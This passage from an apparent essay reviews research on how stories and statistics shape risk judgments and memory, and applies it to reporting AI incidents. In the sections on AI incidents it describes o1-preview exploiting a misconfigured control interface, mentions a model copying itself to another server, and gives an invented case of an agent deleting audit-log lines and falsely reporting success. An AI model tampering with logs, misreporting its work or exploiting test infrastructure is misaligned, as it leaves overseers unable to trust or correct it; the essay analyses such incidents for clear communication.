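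Worrell (2006), in *Exemplification of Health Messages in the Media*, notes that Krupat and colleagues found conditions in 1997 under which an abstract base rate may have more influence than a concrete case. Worrell set out to test whether the usefulness of the information was one of those conditions.

### Which judgments move

One of two meta-analyses of this research, from 2019, covered 26 effects and 5,480 participants. It found that messages with individual cases persuaded people more than messages with base rates or without cases, with a small to moderate average effect size of 0.26. Because it measured persuasion rather than errors in estimating frequency, this result supports only one of the theory's predictions. The researchers acknowledged criticism that many of the theory's other predictions lack empirical support.

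The second, from 2020, is more relevant here because it separated perceptions of the world from personal judgments. Cases seemed to have the strongest effect on estimates of how common something is and on perceived public opinion. However, the overall effects became less robust when the researchers accounted for many measurements coming from the same studies. Counting ten answers from one group of participants as ten independent tests makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

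Individual experiments have also found effects on perceived personal risk. *News Effects* describes one in which viewers who saw highly emotional footage of salmonella victims thought themselves at greater risk from fast food than viewers who saw calm footage or no victims. But the pooled evidence gives less reason to expect cases to change these personal judgments than to change judgments of how common a problem is. A case in a campaign could therefore convince people that a problem is common without convincing them that it concerns them or that they should act.

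### When cases and figures disagree

The effect is easiest to measure when the cases and the figures imply different rates. In *The Influence of Narrative v. Statistical Information on Perceiving Vaccination Risks*, Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues (2011) simulated an online bulletin board where people described what happened after a vaccination. In the first experiment, one, two or four of the ten posts reported side effects. The more posts reported them, the riskier participants thought the vaccine was and the less willing they were to get it.

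In the second experiment, the stated risk was either 20 or 40 percent, and either two or four of the ten posts reported side effects. The posts and the statistic varied over the same range, but the posts had more influence. If the statistic had come from 1,000 people, adding the posts should barely have mattered. With a stated risk of 20 percent, the combined rate would be 20.0 percent if two posts reported side effects and 20.2 percent if four did. Emotional posts had a greater effect on perceived risk than unemotional ones, but richness of detail made no difference.

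In the first of the 2015 experiments by Betsch and colleagues, 277 students read that a vaccine against an invented disease had a 5 or 40 percent risk of side effects. They then read 20 posts, of which one or eight reported side effects. The table shows how strongly the students' answers followed each source. With this design, readers can treat the numbers roughly as correlations.

| Question | Influence of the statistic | Influence of the posts |
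| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of side effects, in percent | .81 | .15 |
| Probability of side effects, on a seven-point scale | .56 | .16 (not significant) |
| How risky is the vaccination? | .29 | .43 |

The posts outweighed the base rate only when students answered the general question about risk, not when they had to name a percentage. Part of that influence may be reasonable, because "how risky" covers how bad the side effects are as well as how likely they are, and a post about a week of fever gives readers information about severity that a percentage doesn't.

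This is hard to reconcile with the carjacking experiment, in which people misjudged a proportion even though they had read it. The most likely reason for the difference is that the vaccine statistic was easier to use. It was a single number with a diagram, and about 96 percent of the students could repeat it afterwards. The carjacking article gave four rates, some readers got only verbal comparisons, and others answered a week later.

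### A case that the statistic already counts

Line and colleagues designed a stricter test. Participants read about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections relieved chronic headaches in 87.3 percent of 1,000 patients. Some then read about Jamie, a patient in the trial who had no side effects but whose headaches continued after the injection. The trial's results already included Jamie among the 127 patients for whom the treatment failed, so reading about her should not have changed anyone's estimate.

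In three experiments, people who read about Jamie rated the treatment as less effective than people who read only the statistic. They were also less willing to give it to a child and, in two of the experiments, clearly less willing to try it themselves. A version of the story in which Jamie's headaches improved made no difference when people read it with the statistic.

Perhaps participants assumed, as would be sensible in ordinary conversation, that the researchers wouldn't have mentioned Jamie unless she mattered. Line and colleagues reply that the story in which Jamie gets better should then have affected their ratings too. That reply is only partly convincing, because people who have just read about an 87.3 percent success rate already expect Jamie to get better, so a story in which she does gives them little reason to change their rating.

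Betsch and colleagues have better evidence on this point. In their second experiment in 2015, they let some people skip the posts, which suggests to participants that the posts are not essential. About 78 percent of those people read them anyway, and the posts affected perceived risk about as much as when everyone had to read them. But the researchers still offered the posts, so some people may have taken the offer as a hint that the posts were relevant.

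In a more realistic fourth experiment, Line and colleagues gave 1,408 people material from real decision aids, the leaflets that help patients weigh up a treatment, on epidurals, hormonal coils and a test for the human papillomavirus. Some people first read a patient's unhappy account of the treatment or test. The account still made people less willing to try or recommend the treatments. Its effect on ratings of effectiveness was about an eighth as large as that of Jamie's account, and the interval around it just reached zero.

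Everyone received a decision aid, so the experiment can't show whether the aids explain this smaller effect. The accounts also differed from Jamie's. The woman with the coil described months of pain and depression, and someone who becomes reluctant to have a coil after reading that isn't necessarily making a mistake about the statistics. The headache experiments are therefore better evidence of bias. The decision-aid experiment is more useful for judging how much an unhappy patient's account matters in practice.

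### Remedies

Several obvious remedies have failed. Readers were still swayed by the carjacking article when it gave exact percentages, and by the story of the woman on welfare when they were told she was atypical. When Line and colleagues paired the unhappy Jamie with a patient whose headaches improved, the second patient didn't consistently undo the effect of the first. Betsch and colleagues found in 2015 that showing the statistic after the posts instead of before them didn't help either.

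Removing emotional language may not stop a story from persuading people either. In *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024) gave 1,309 people the same facts about an invented drug, either as bullet points or as a journalist's account of looking into it for a friend. They wrote the story to be balanced and unemotional, but its readers were more opposed to licensing the drug than those who read the bullet points (d = 0.18). Freeman and colleagues suspect that small differences in wording made the drug's risks more noticeable.

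Pictographs, which show a rate as, for example, 75 coloured figures out of 100, have a better record of countering anecdotes. In *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning*, Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) asked people to choose between two treatments for chest pain. Bypass surgery had the higher success rate, but the anecdotes didn't reflect this. With a pictograph, 40 percent chose surgery, compared with 27 percent without one. A quiz about the trade-off between the treatments made no difference (27 percent with it and 28 percent without).

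Line and colleagues added a pictograph to the headache trial. On the scale of their statistical model, the anecdote about Jamie lowered ratings of the treatment's effectiveness by 1.49 and the pictograph raised them by 1.02. The anecdote lowered ratings just as much among people who saw the pictograph, so people who saw both ended up about 0.47 below people who saw only the statistic. The pictograph offset about two thirds of the anecdote's effect. It seems to have made the statistic more persuasive without making the anecdote any less so.

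Warning people about the bias can also help. In an online experiment with 458 people, a disclaimer about the bias made people less influenced by a simulated patient network (Betsch, Renkewitz and Haase, 2013, *Effect of narrative reports about vaccine adverse events and bias-awareness disclaimers*). Some of these people saw only summary statistics, though, so the disclaimer may have made them warier of good evidence as well as of stories. Similarly, the lesson about identifiable victims reduced donations to Rokia without increasing donations to anyone else.

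An easier remedy is to ask people for a percentage first. In the first 2015 experiment, the influence of the posts on perceived risk was .43 when people answered the risk question first, but .16 when they had already estimated the probability. The influence of the statistic rose from .29 to .51. Writers could ask readers to guess or repeat a rate before reading the case, though none of these experiments tested this in an article.

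The most natural remedy is to choose cases in proportion to the statistics. Freeman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ubel and colleagues in which 75 percent of patients benefited from surgery. More people chose the surgery after reading about three successes and one failure than after reading about one of each. But Betsch and colleagues point out that this difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for the number of testimonials, so three recommendations may just have been more persuasive than one. The method is also useless for rare events, because a proportional selection for the drug that gives 1 patient in 10,000 a rash would have to include 9,999 patients who didn't get one.

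### What an AI incident can show

In one hacking exercise, OpenAI's o1-preview found a badly configured control interface and used it to get the answer. If the account is accurate, this single case proves that a model could do this, at least in that setting, and refutes the claim that an AI system will never solve a task in a way its testers didn't intend. It also shows step by step how this happened, which a rate would not.

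The incident can't show how often models behave this way. The story would read the same whether o1-preview did it once in ten attempts or once in 10,000. Counting published incidents doesn't give the rate either. People write up the runs in which something strange happens and ignore the rest, which makes strange behaviour look more common than it is. Some incidents also go unnoticed or unpublished, which has the opposite effect. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* argues that people can't understand and correct for the way a sample came about, so any bias in the sample carries over into their judgments.

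The hospital calculation can't show how much the o1-preview incident should change someone's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. The 5 percent in the AI Impacts survey is the median of researchers' opinions, not a frequency of past catastrophes, and the incident is not an example of the outcome they were estimating. A reader whose estimate rises after hearing about the incident may therefore be reasoning well.

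Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far one incident could reasonably raise a reader's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. Suppose she starts at 5 percent. She thinks an incident like this had a 90 percent chance of occurring by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. The incident multiplies her odds by 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, which raises her estimate to about 7.3 percent. If she had expected such incidents in either case, her estimate should hardly move, and a tenth similar report should move it less than the first. A jump from 5 to 30 percent would require the incident to be about eight times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't, which is hard to defend for a harmless exercise.

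A harmless incident could also lead readers to underestimate how much harm AI systems could do. Nobody was hurt in the o1-preview exercise, and a reader who takes it as typical may conclude that AI systems misbehave in clever but minor ways. If individual cases displace base rates when people estimate frequency, they may also do so when people estimate severity, and a campaign built on harmless incidents could make the worst outcomes seem less plausible.

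Focus groups have discussed a real AI incident, but measuring this bias would take an experiment with a known rate. Suppose researchers ran a model 1,000 times and it broke a rule in 20 of those runs. Every participant would read that the rate was 2 percent, and half would also read an account of one of the 20 runs. All of them would then estimate in how many of the next 1,000 runs the model would break the rule, and rate how dangerous the model is. As with Jamie, the statistic already includes the incident, so any difference between the groups' average estimates would be a bias. The danger ratings would be harder to interpret, because readers might learn from the account how serious a broken rule can be.

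A writer who reports an AI incident can reduce the problem by including the number of attempts, if the developer has published it. In "In one of 50 test runs, the model copied itself to another server", the opening phrase adds only six words and gives readers the rate as well as the case. When the number isn't available, "the model did this at least once" is more accurate than "models are doing this".

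## Messages that give a story and statistics together

A writer doesn't have to choose between a story and a statistic. A leaflet can describe one patient and then give the infection rate. The story and the numbers may contradict each other, as Jamie's did in the headache trial, but usually a writer wants both to support the same conclusion. Using both could then have several effects:

- Each could persuade independently, so that the two effects add up.
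- The story could illustrate the number by showing what it means for one person.
- The number could show that the story is typical, which makes it harder to dismiss as a freak case.
- One could distract readers from the other.

Suppose a statistic alone raises agreement by 0.15 standard deviations and a story alone raises it by 0.10, compared with a message that has neither. If the effects are independent, a message with both should raise agreement by 0.25. The increase should be larger if the story illustrates the statistic or the statistic makes the story more credible. It should be smaller if one distracts from the other, perhaps even smaller than the increase from the statistic alone. Testing this requires four versions of a message (neither, statistic only, story only, and both), and most experiments on combinations leave out at least one.

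### How much the second form adds

Allen and colleagues used all four versions in their experiment with 1,270 students.

| Version | Average agreement | Standard deviation | Advantage over neither (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story and statistic | 17.91 | 5.16 | 0.13 |
| Statistic only | 17.58 | 5.21 | 0.07 |
| Story only | 17.32 | 4.99 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 17.22 | 5.11 | |

The combined message ranked first, and Allen and colleagues recommend it to anyone who wants to change attitudes as much as possible. But it beat the statistic alone by only d = 0.06. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small would require about 3,900 people per version, and this experiment had about 320. The separate gains from the statistic and the story add up to 0.46 points, while the combination gained 0.69. The extra 0.23 is uncertain by about 1.1 points either way, so the results are consistent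 with the story and the statistic working independently, distracting somewhat from each other, or somewhat reinforcing each other.

Allen and colleagues tested whether agreement rose in the order they had predicted (neither, story, statistic, both), not whether the combination was more persuasive than the statistic alone. They report a correlation of .081. If the four groups were equal in size, the averages and standard deviations in the table give a correlation of only about .05, which would fall just short of statistical significance.

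Length can't explain why the combined version did better, because all four versions were about equally long. The students also rated the writer as equally credible in all four, so adding numbers to the story didn't make the writer more believable in this study.

Vaccination research is often cited in favour of combining stories with statistics. *Vaccine communication*, a review by Nan (2026), relies on an experiment about the human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. In it, 174 college students who had not had the vaccine read a story, statistics, or a hybrid message with both. Those who read the hybrid message thought they were more likely to get HPV than those who read either form alone. Higher perceived risk was associated with a stronger intention to get the vaccine if it was free. But with about 58 students per type of message, the difference between any two types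 is uncertain by more than a third of a standard deviation either way.

Two larger experiments with mothers found less benefit from combining a story with statistics. In *Mothers' Perceptions of their Daughters' Susceptibility to HPV-related Risk Factors*, Pot, Van Keulen and colleagues (2019) gave 375 Dutch mothers statistics, a story, both or neither. Statistics made the mothers think their daughters were more susceptible to HPV. The story had no detectable effect, alone or with the statistics, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a small benefit from combining them.

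*Persuasiveness of Statistics and Patients' and Mothers' Narratives in Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2018) reports the even larger trial with Japanese mothers, which measured on a six-point scale how likely they were to have their daughters vaccinated. Mothers who read nothing averaged 2.30, and those who read statistics averaged 2.81. Other groups read the same statistics plus a story about cervical cancer, told by either the patient or her mother. After adjustment for the mothers' prior intentions, the averages were 2.76 for statistics alone, 2.82 with the patient's story and 2.84 with the mother's story. Only the mother's story made a significant difference compared with statistics alone, with a d of about 0.08. Adding the story also made the text almost 50% longer, so even that small gain might have come from the extra length.

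The results might differ because the students were judging their own risk and the mothers their daughters', but there were so few students that chance is at least as likely an explanation. *Vaccine communication* mentions only the favourable experiment. *Exploring the Use of Storytelling in Vaccination*, another review, lists hybrid messages among the things that might strengthen a story but doesn't assess whether they do.

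### Combinations that did worse

Adding a story can also weaken a statistic's effect. Wolf, Perko and Thijssen (2020), in *How to Communicate Food Safety after Radiological Contamination*, showed 618 Belgian adults a mock news article about food from Fukushima, the Japanese region that had a nuclear accident in 2011. One version stated that the produce was below the legal limit of 100 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram. A second quoted a vegetable farmer who said his produce was safe, and a third quoted the farmer giving the number as well.

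Readers of the number alone agreed with the article more than readers of the combined version did (d = 0.23) or readers of the farmer's story alone did (d = 0.36). Wolf and colleagues suggest that the story may have diluted the number, though they add that a short article left little room to connect the two. Readers might also have trusted the number less in the combined version because it came from a man who needed to sell vegetables. The combined version did score slightly lower on credibility than the number alone, but the difference (d = 0.09) could easily be due to chance.

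The donation experiments suggest the same thing, since Rokia's story raised less money when famine statistics came with it. But donors might have given less because they were thinking about how little $5 would do for millions of people, which isn't a problem for a message meant only to win agreement.

Statistics can support a story only if readers see how the two are related, and many may not. Hornikx (2018), in *Combining Anecdotal and Statistical Evidence in Real-Life Discourse*, gave people a realistic message on a subject that mattered to them. Adding statistics to the anecdote did not make the message more persuasive, and neither did using a better anecdote. Hornikx also analysed the thoughts readers reported and found that only some readers had understood how the anecdote and the statistics were connected.

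The story and the statistic in a message can also be less closely connected than they seem. Allen and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of evidence with a story about Joan, who got straight A's until she started using crack cocaine and was in jail within a year, and a statistic that half of the crack users in a study of 2,000 students dropped out of school. A speaker could use both to argue that drugs ruin lives. But the statistic doesn't cover how many crack users go to jail, so we can't conclude from it that Joan's story is typical.

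### Facts inside a story

Where a message places its facts may matter as much as whether it includes a story. Krause and Rucker (2020), in *Strategic Storytelling*, examined the common advice that marketers should put their facts inside a story. In three experiments, they compared facts inside a story with the same facts alone. The story made weak facts more persuasive and strong facts less persuasive.

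Krause and Rucker's explanation starts from the common view that stories reduce counterarguing, which by itself could only make a message more persuasive. They propose that readers who raise fewer objections are also thinking less about the facts in general, and so overlook both the flaws in weak facts and the merits of strong ones.

One mechanism can have both effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that strong facts alone raise agreement by 0.40, while weak facts alone lower it by 0.20 because readers find them feeble. If a story halves the influence of the facts it contains, the strong facts raise agreement by only 0.20 and the weak ones lower it by only 0.10. Compared with the facts alone, the story reduces agreement by 0.20 when the facts are strong and increases it by 0.10 when they are weak. Smith and Shaffer found a similar pattern with vivid detail that didn't fit the argument.

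So someone with strong evidence can still use a story, but should be wary of scattering the evidence through the plot. A follow-up paper, *Fact versus Fiction* (Krause-Galoni and Rucker, 2023), compared advertisements that spread their arguments through a story with advertisements that grouped them at one point in it. Readers thought more about the grouped arguments and were no less absorbed in the story. When the arguments were strong, grouping them made the advertisement more persuasive.

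This might explain some of the disagreement among the other experiments. In the Fukushima experiment, the number appeared inside the farmer's account, and the combination did worse than the number alone. The Japanese mothers got the same block of statistics with or without a story, and adding the story did no harm. But those experiments also differed in topic, length and audience, so placement is only one possible explanation. The advice also requires the writer to know whether her readers will find her evidence strong. One reader might find the 5 percent median from the AI Impacts survey alarming, while another might see it as a guess by people who can't know.

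### Pictures that build up a rate

A writer can also connect cases to a rate without telling anyone's story. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, tested a series of pictures that use small icons to represent people and add one step of the calculation at a time. These displays have no particular characters, so despite the name they are not narratives in the usual sense.

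The first experiment took place the day before Thanksgiving in 2020. Some participants saw pictures of a fictional community where 4 percent of people had Covid-19, with a step-by-step explanation of why a dinner for ten had about a 40 percent chance of including an infected person. Other participants saw only the final chart, the chart with a paragraph from a personal account of catching the virus at a holiday dinner, or the whole one-page account. Fansher and colleagues analysed the answers of the 532 people who planned to eat with others.

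Estimates of the risk rose in all four groups, with no reliable difference between them. On a scale from 0 to 100, concern fell by about 5 points among people who saw only the chart, rose by about 4 among those who read the whole account, and barely changed in the other two groups. The paragraph may therefore have stopped the chart from reassuring people, but only the whole account's effect on concern differed from the chart's by the strict standard the researchers had set for so many comparisons. Because the combined version contained only a fraction of the account, the experiment can't show what a chart would add to a full story.

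The second experiment used an imaginary disease and measured how well people felt they understood the 40 percent figure and how much they trusted the data. This time, concern did not differ reliably between the groups. The table shows the difference, in points out of 100, between each group and the people who saw only the chart.

| What people saw | Felt understanding | Trust in the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
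| Step-by-step pictures | +12.4 | +8.8 |
| Chart and paragraph | −1.1 | +2.5 |
| Whole account, with the figure in its last paragraph | −5.5 | +6.2 |

Only the two differences for the step-by-step pictures met the researchers' standard. A personal account shows what the disease is like but doesn't explain where 40 percent comes from, so it makes sense that it didn't improve understanding. But the gain in trust had little effect on concern. In the researchers' statistical model, the pictures raised concern by less than one point through understanding and trust.

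The figure itself is also too high. If infections are independent, the chance that at least one of ten people is infected is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

The 40 percent figure would be correct only if two infected people never sat at the same table, so it was slightly wrong. People who saw the pictures still felt that they understood it better, and trusted it more. A clear explanation makes a rate more convincing even when the rate is wrong.

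### An AI incident and its rate

Here is an invented incident report, followed by figures that show how representative it is.

> A developer asked an AI agent to repair a billing program and told it to leave the audit log alone. The agent couldn't get the program to run. It deleted the 40 lines of the log that recorded its failed attempts, and reported that the repair was finished. The developer ran the same test 200 times. The agent changed the log in 31 runs, and in 24 of those it also reported that the repair was finished.

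The agent changed the log in 15.5 percent of the runs, so most runs were nothing like the story. But it also made a false report in 77 percent of the runs where it changed the log, so the story is a fair example of those runs. Readers need both figures, because the first alone would leave them wondering whether the false report was a fluke, and the second alone might make them think that the agent nearly always misbehaves.

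The research supports some features of this report better than others.

| Feature | Tested or inferred | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using both a story and figures | Tested on other topics | Small gains, no gain or a loss, compared with figures alone |
| Keeping the figures together | Partly tested | Krause-Galoni and Rucker grouped arguments inside advertising stories, not after them |
| Putting the story first | Inferred | Allen and colleagues left order as an open question |
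| Giving the story about two thirds of the space | Inferred | None of these experiments varied the proportion |
| Stating how typical the story is | Inferred | Readers of the welfare story ignored a label, but the label contained no count |
| Taking the figures from the developer's test records | Inferred | One possible reading of the Fukushima result |

The closest evidence on whether the story or the statistics should come first is from Betsch and colleagues, who found that people gave a statistic no more weight when it followed the cases than when it came before them. However, their cases and statistics often disagreed. When the two agree, putting the figures first might help readers see the story as one of the 31 runs, while putting the story first might give them a reason to care about the figures.

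Since many of Hornikx's readers missed the link between the anecdote and the statistics, the writer could also draw the 200 runs as squares, colour 31 of them and label one as the run in the story. Nobody seems to have tested such a display with an AI incident, but a researcher could easily compare it with the text alone. The researcher should ask readers both how many of the next 200 runs would go wrong and how worried they are, because the display could improve their estimates without changing their level of worry.

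The choice is harder if the rate is low. If the agent had changed the log in only one of the 200 runs, many readers would consider that weak evidence of danger. Krause and Rucker's result suggests that the report would persuade more of them if the number were placed in the middle of the story, but they would also be less likely to notice how rare the incident was.

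## How long the effects of stories and statistics last

Most experiments on stories and statistics measure people's views within minutes of reading. That is soon enough for a charity that asks for money at the end of a letter. But someone who reads a warning about AI may not vote or write to a politician until months later, and by then the message that was more persuasive at first could have become the less persuasive one.

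### The product-review experiment

The economists Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) designed the product-review experiment in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* to measure how long evidence affects beliefs. Participants read a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing more about a third, then estimated the probability that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive. They knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible estimate before reading any evidence was 50 percent.

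One statistic was that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. The stories were typically six or seven sentences long. In one, a man called Justin gets stale fish and sushi rolls that fall apart, leaves the restaurant determined not to return, and gives it a negative review.

Everyone answered straight away and again a day later, without seeing the evidence a second time. They knew from the start that it would matter for their pay on both days. One participant in ten could win $30, with a chance that depended on one of their answers:

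chance of winning, in percent = 100 − (estimate − truth)² / 100

The true value is 100 if the chosen review is positive and 0 if it is negative. This rule rewards honest answers. Someone who believes the probability is 70 percent has a 79 percent chance of winning if she says 70, but only a 70 percent chance if she says 100.

The researchers measured how far each piece of evidence moved people's estimates from 50 percent in the direction it pointed. In the published version (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024), the effects fade at almost the same rates as in the working paper. TEBI's *Why market narratives survive being proven wrong*, an article on a website for investors, gives the published averages.

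| Evidence | Version | Shift at once (points) | Shift after a day (points) | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistic | 2022 | 20.63 | 5.60 | 73% |
| Story | 2022 | 18.26 | 12.33 | 32% |
| Statistic | 2024 | 21.76 | 5.93 | 73% |
| Story | 2024 | 18.19 | 12.28 | 32% |

Statistics had slightly more effect than stories at first, but after a day stories had about twice as much effect. Graeber and colleagues call this difference in fading the "story-statistic gap."

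It was reasonable for one review to move people nearly as far as a whole sample did. When every number of positive reviews is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the positive share after seeing s positive reviews out of n is about (s + 1) / (n + 2). This gives 5/15, or 33 percent, for 4 positive reviews out of 13, and also 1/3 for a single negative review. On average, the statistics justified a shift of 22.0 points and the single reviews a shift of 18.7, so people's first answers were about right. Most of the change by the next day therefore made their answers less accurate.

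The analysis may exaggerate the gap a little, because the researchers excluded people who moved in the wrong direction after a statistic but not people who did so after a story. This removes some of the weakest first reactions to statistics, which makes the later drop look steeper. The exclusion probably accounts for little of such a large gap, and the researchers also found a large difference in what people remembered.

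### When the story overtakes the statistic

The story must have overtaken the statistic at some point during the day, but nobody measured beliefs in between. If each effect shrinks by a constant percentage every hour, the shifts after t hours are

statistic: 21.76 × (5.93 / 21.76)^(t/24)

story: 18.19 × (12.28 / 18.19)^(t/24)

The effects of the story and the statistic are equal after about 4.7 hours. With the 2022 figures, this takes about 3.2 hours because the statistic's initial lead is smaller.

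The constant rate of forgetting is an assumption. If people forget most in the first hour, the story's effect exceeds the statistic's sooner, and if they forget mainly overnight, this happens later. The experiment also ended after a day, so TEBI's summary that "the story wins the week" goes beyond the evidence.

### Forgetting as the cause

On the second day, participants also wrote down whatever they remembered about each product. Graeber and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it gave the type of evidence and whether that evidence was positive or negative. By this standard, 61 percent remembered the story and 27 percent the statistic. Only 7 percent could repeat the exact statistic, while 45 percent mentioned some detail of the story unprompted.

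Forgetting alone nearly explains the gap. If people who remembered the evidence kept their whole shift and everyone else went back to 50 percent, the average shift after a day would be 0.61 × 18.26, or about 11.2 points, for stories and 0.27 × 20.63, or about 5.5 points, for statistics. The actual figures in 2022 were 12.3 and 5.6. Graeber and colleagues also found that, among people who correctly remembered the evidence, there was virtually no difference in how well its effect had lasted.

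To explain why people forget statistics more often, the researchers use a model in which a question works as a cue. The cue can bring back any memory that resembles it, so the right memory has to compete with others, which is called interference. Models of this kind usually calculate the chance of recall as

similarity of the right memory to the cue / total similarity of all memories to the cue

Here is an example with invented numbers. Justin's story is about fish, waiters and a restaurant, so its similarity to a question about the restaurant is 6. The memory of "4 of 13" has little to connect it with restaurants, so its similarity is 2. If the similarities of all other memories add up to 1, the chance of recall is 6/7, or 86 percent, for the story and 2/3, or 67 percent, for the statistic. If they add up to 3, the chances are 67 and 40 percent. More competition lowers both chances, but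 in this example it lowers the statistic's more.

Graeber and colleagues tested the model by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Result after a day |
| --- | --- |
| People imagined a typical review when they read the statistic | The statistic's effect lasted better, although its first effect was the same |
| One, three or six products instead of always three | The story-statistic gap grew with the number of products |
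| Stories more like one another | The stories' effect faded more |
| Products more like one another | Both effects faded more |

The result for the imagined review is the most useful one for writers. Participants made the review up, so it contained no information about the product, yet it helped them remember an accurate estimate. The whole finding may apply less to someone who hears only one striking figure about a subject, because the gap was smallest for participants with one product.

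The evidence for the top half of the formula changed between the two versions. The 2022 experiments gave at best weak support for the idea that a memory lasts better when it is more similar to the cue. The published article's abstract, as shown on the page for *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that people recalled stories better when the content was more similar to the cue. Interference had support in both versions.

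Strong feeling doesn't seem to be the main reason people remembered the stories. Some participants read a positive or negative review whose story had neutral or mixed details. They remembered it correctly in 49 and 55 percent of cases respectively, compared with 61 percent when all the details pointed the same way. Even the neutral stories were remembered far better than the statistics. People also spent longer on stories (a median of 42 seconds, compared with 32 for statistics), but those who spent longer didn't show a clearly different pattern.

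The participants couldn't look anything up and had no earlier opinion about the products. A patient who keeps a leaflet on the fridge doesn't need to remember the infection rate, and a voter who already thinks a risk is high won't go back to an estimate of 50 percent when she forgets a figure.

### Follow-ups after weeks or months

The studies that Oschatz and Marker pooled cover a longer period and more familiar subjects. All 14 measured people's views right after a single message and again at least once, 1 to 180 days later (62 on average). Nearly all were about health. The table shows how much more persuasive stories were than non-narrative messages, in standard deviations with 95 percent intervals.

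| Outcome | At once | At follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All outcomes | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Beliefs | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |
| Attitudes | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Intentions | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
| Behaviour | Not measured | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |

Before seeing these results, Oschatz and Marker thought stories' lead could plausibly shrink, grow or stay the same. It could shrink because people absorbed in a story think less about its claims, and opinions formed with little thought tend not to last. It could grow because people keep thinking about a gripping story for days. The overall lead hardly changed, and they concluded that the effects of both kinds of message wear off together.

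Oschatz and Marker also found that the lead was smaller in later follow-up measurements, with a coefficient of −0.002 (p = .037), which they describe as close to zero. But they measured time in days, and if the coefficient is per day, the lead would shrink by about 0.12 over two months, which is most of its average size. The studies with longer follow-ups may have used weaker stories, so this isn't good evidence that the lead disappears, but it is a reason not to assume that it lasts for half a year.

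### Why both results can be right

Graeber and colleagues found that the story became much more persuasive than the statistic within a day. This conflicts less than it seems to with Oschatz and Marker's finding that stories had a small advantage that stayed about the same for weeks.

The main reason is the message that stories are compared with. A brochure explaining why smoking is harmful gives a reader far more to connect with a later question about smoking than "4 of 13" does. If imagining one review makes a statistic's effect last longer, the effect of a page of reasons may last about as long as a story's. So stories could have a large advantage in memory over bare numbers but little or none over explanations.

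The outcomes also differ. To repeat an estimate of 33 percent, people need to recall the evidence or the estimate itself, but someone who decided two months ago that she dislikes smoking can still dislike it without remembering the brochure. Beliefs are the outcome closest to Graeber and colleagues', and the stories' lead on beliefs rose from 0.02 to 0.11. The intervals are so wide that this rise could easily be chance, but they are also consistent with a lead that grows over time.

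A constant lead doesn't mean that both effects fade by the same percentage. Suppose that, compared with no message, a story improves attitudes by 0.40 and a brochure improves them by 0.25, so the story leads by 0.15. If each effect then shrinks by 0.15, the lead stays the same, but the story has lost 38 percent of its effect and the brochure 60 percent. Graeber and colleagues measured fading as a percentage, so by their measure the story would have lasted better here too. Oschatz and Marker excluded comparisons with no message, so their results can't show whether, or how much, either effect faded.

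### The sleeper effect

Some researchers have proposed that a story's effect can grow after people finish reading, which is called an absolute sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish this from a relative sleeper effect, in which a message loses influence more slowly than the message it is compared with. The story-statistic gap resembles a relative sleeper effect, since the stories lost a third of their influence but the statistics lost theirs faster.

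Researchers usually explain an absolute sleeper effect with a discounting cue, which is a reason to distrust the message. For example, someone reads a worrying claim about a food additive, then dismisses it when she sees that it comes from a rival manufacturer. A month later she remembers the claim but not where it came from, and she finds it more believable than she did at first.

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether fiction works like this. Readers know that a novelist can make things up, so the label "fiction" could act as the discounting cue. In the experiment, 58 people at the University of Cologne read a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping, in which the characters make 16 claims about the real world. Half of the claims were false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an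 unrelated story. Some participants rated the claims right after reading, and the others two weeks later.

On a nine-point scale, the false claims lowered readers' agreement with the truth by 0.34 points immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Appel and Richter call this increase a marked absolute sleeper effect. Readers also felt less certain of their answers right after reading false claims. This doubt seemed to fade, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

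The evidence for growth is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Different people answered at the two times, with about 29 in each group. The increase of 0.27 points has a standard error of about 0.18, so by itself it could be due to chance. Appel and Richter's significant result compares false claims with true ones, and part of it comes from the true claims, whose effect rose from 0.00 to 0.15.

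The explanation is also uncertain. Forgetting a discounting cue can raise people's agreement only if the cue had lowered it. In Green and Brock's experiments, a story persuaded readers equally whether they believed it was fiction or true, so there would be no lost agreement to recover. Appel and Richter acknowledge that they didn't test this step. They suggest reminding people of the source during the later questions, which should remove the effect if their explanation is right.

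There doesn't seem to be a direct replication. Appel and Mara (2013) cite a 2008 study by Appel and a 2011 study by Jensen and colleagues as further evidence that the influence of fiction lasts. The conference paper *Our House of Cards* cites the 2011 study as evidence that this influence may grow, but adds that nearly all research on fiction and beliefs covers only short-term effects. In Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis, the advantage of fictional stories over non-narrative messages was 0.07 immediately and 0.08 at follow-up. This shows no sign of growth, but the comparison is with another message rather than an unrelated story. It seems reasonable to believe that false claims in fiction can still influence people after two weeks, and to treat the growth as unconfirmed.

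### Remembering a message and being moved by it

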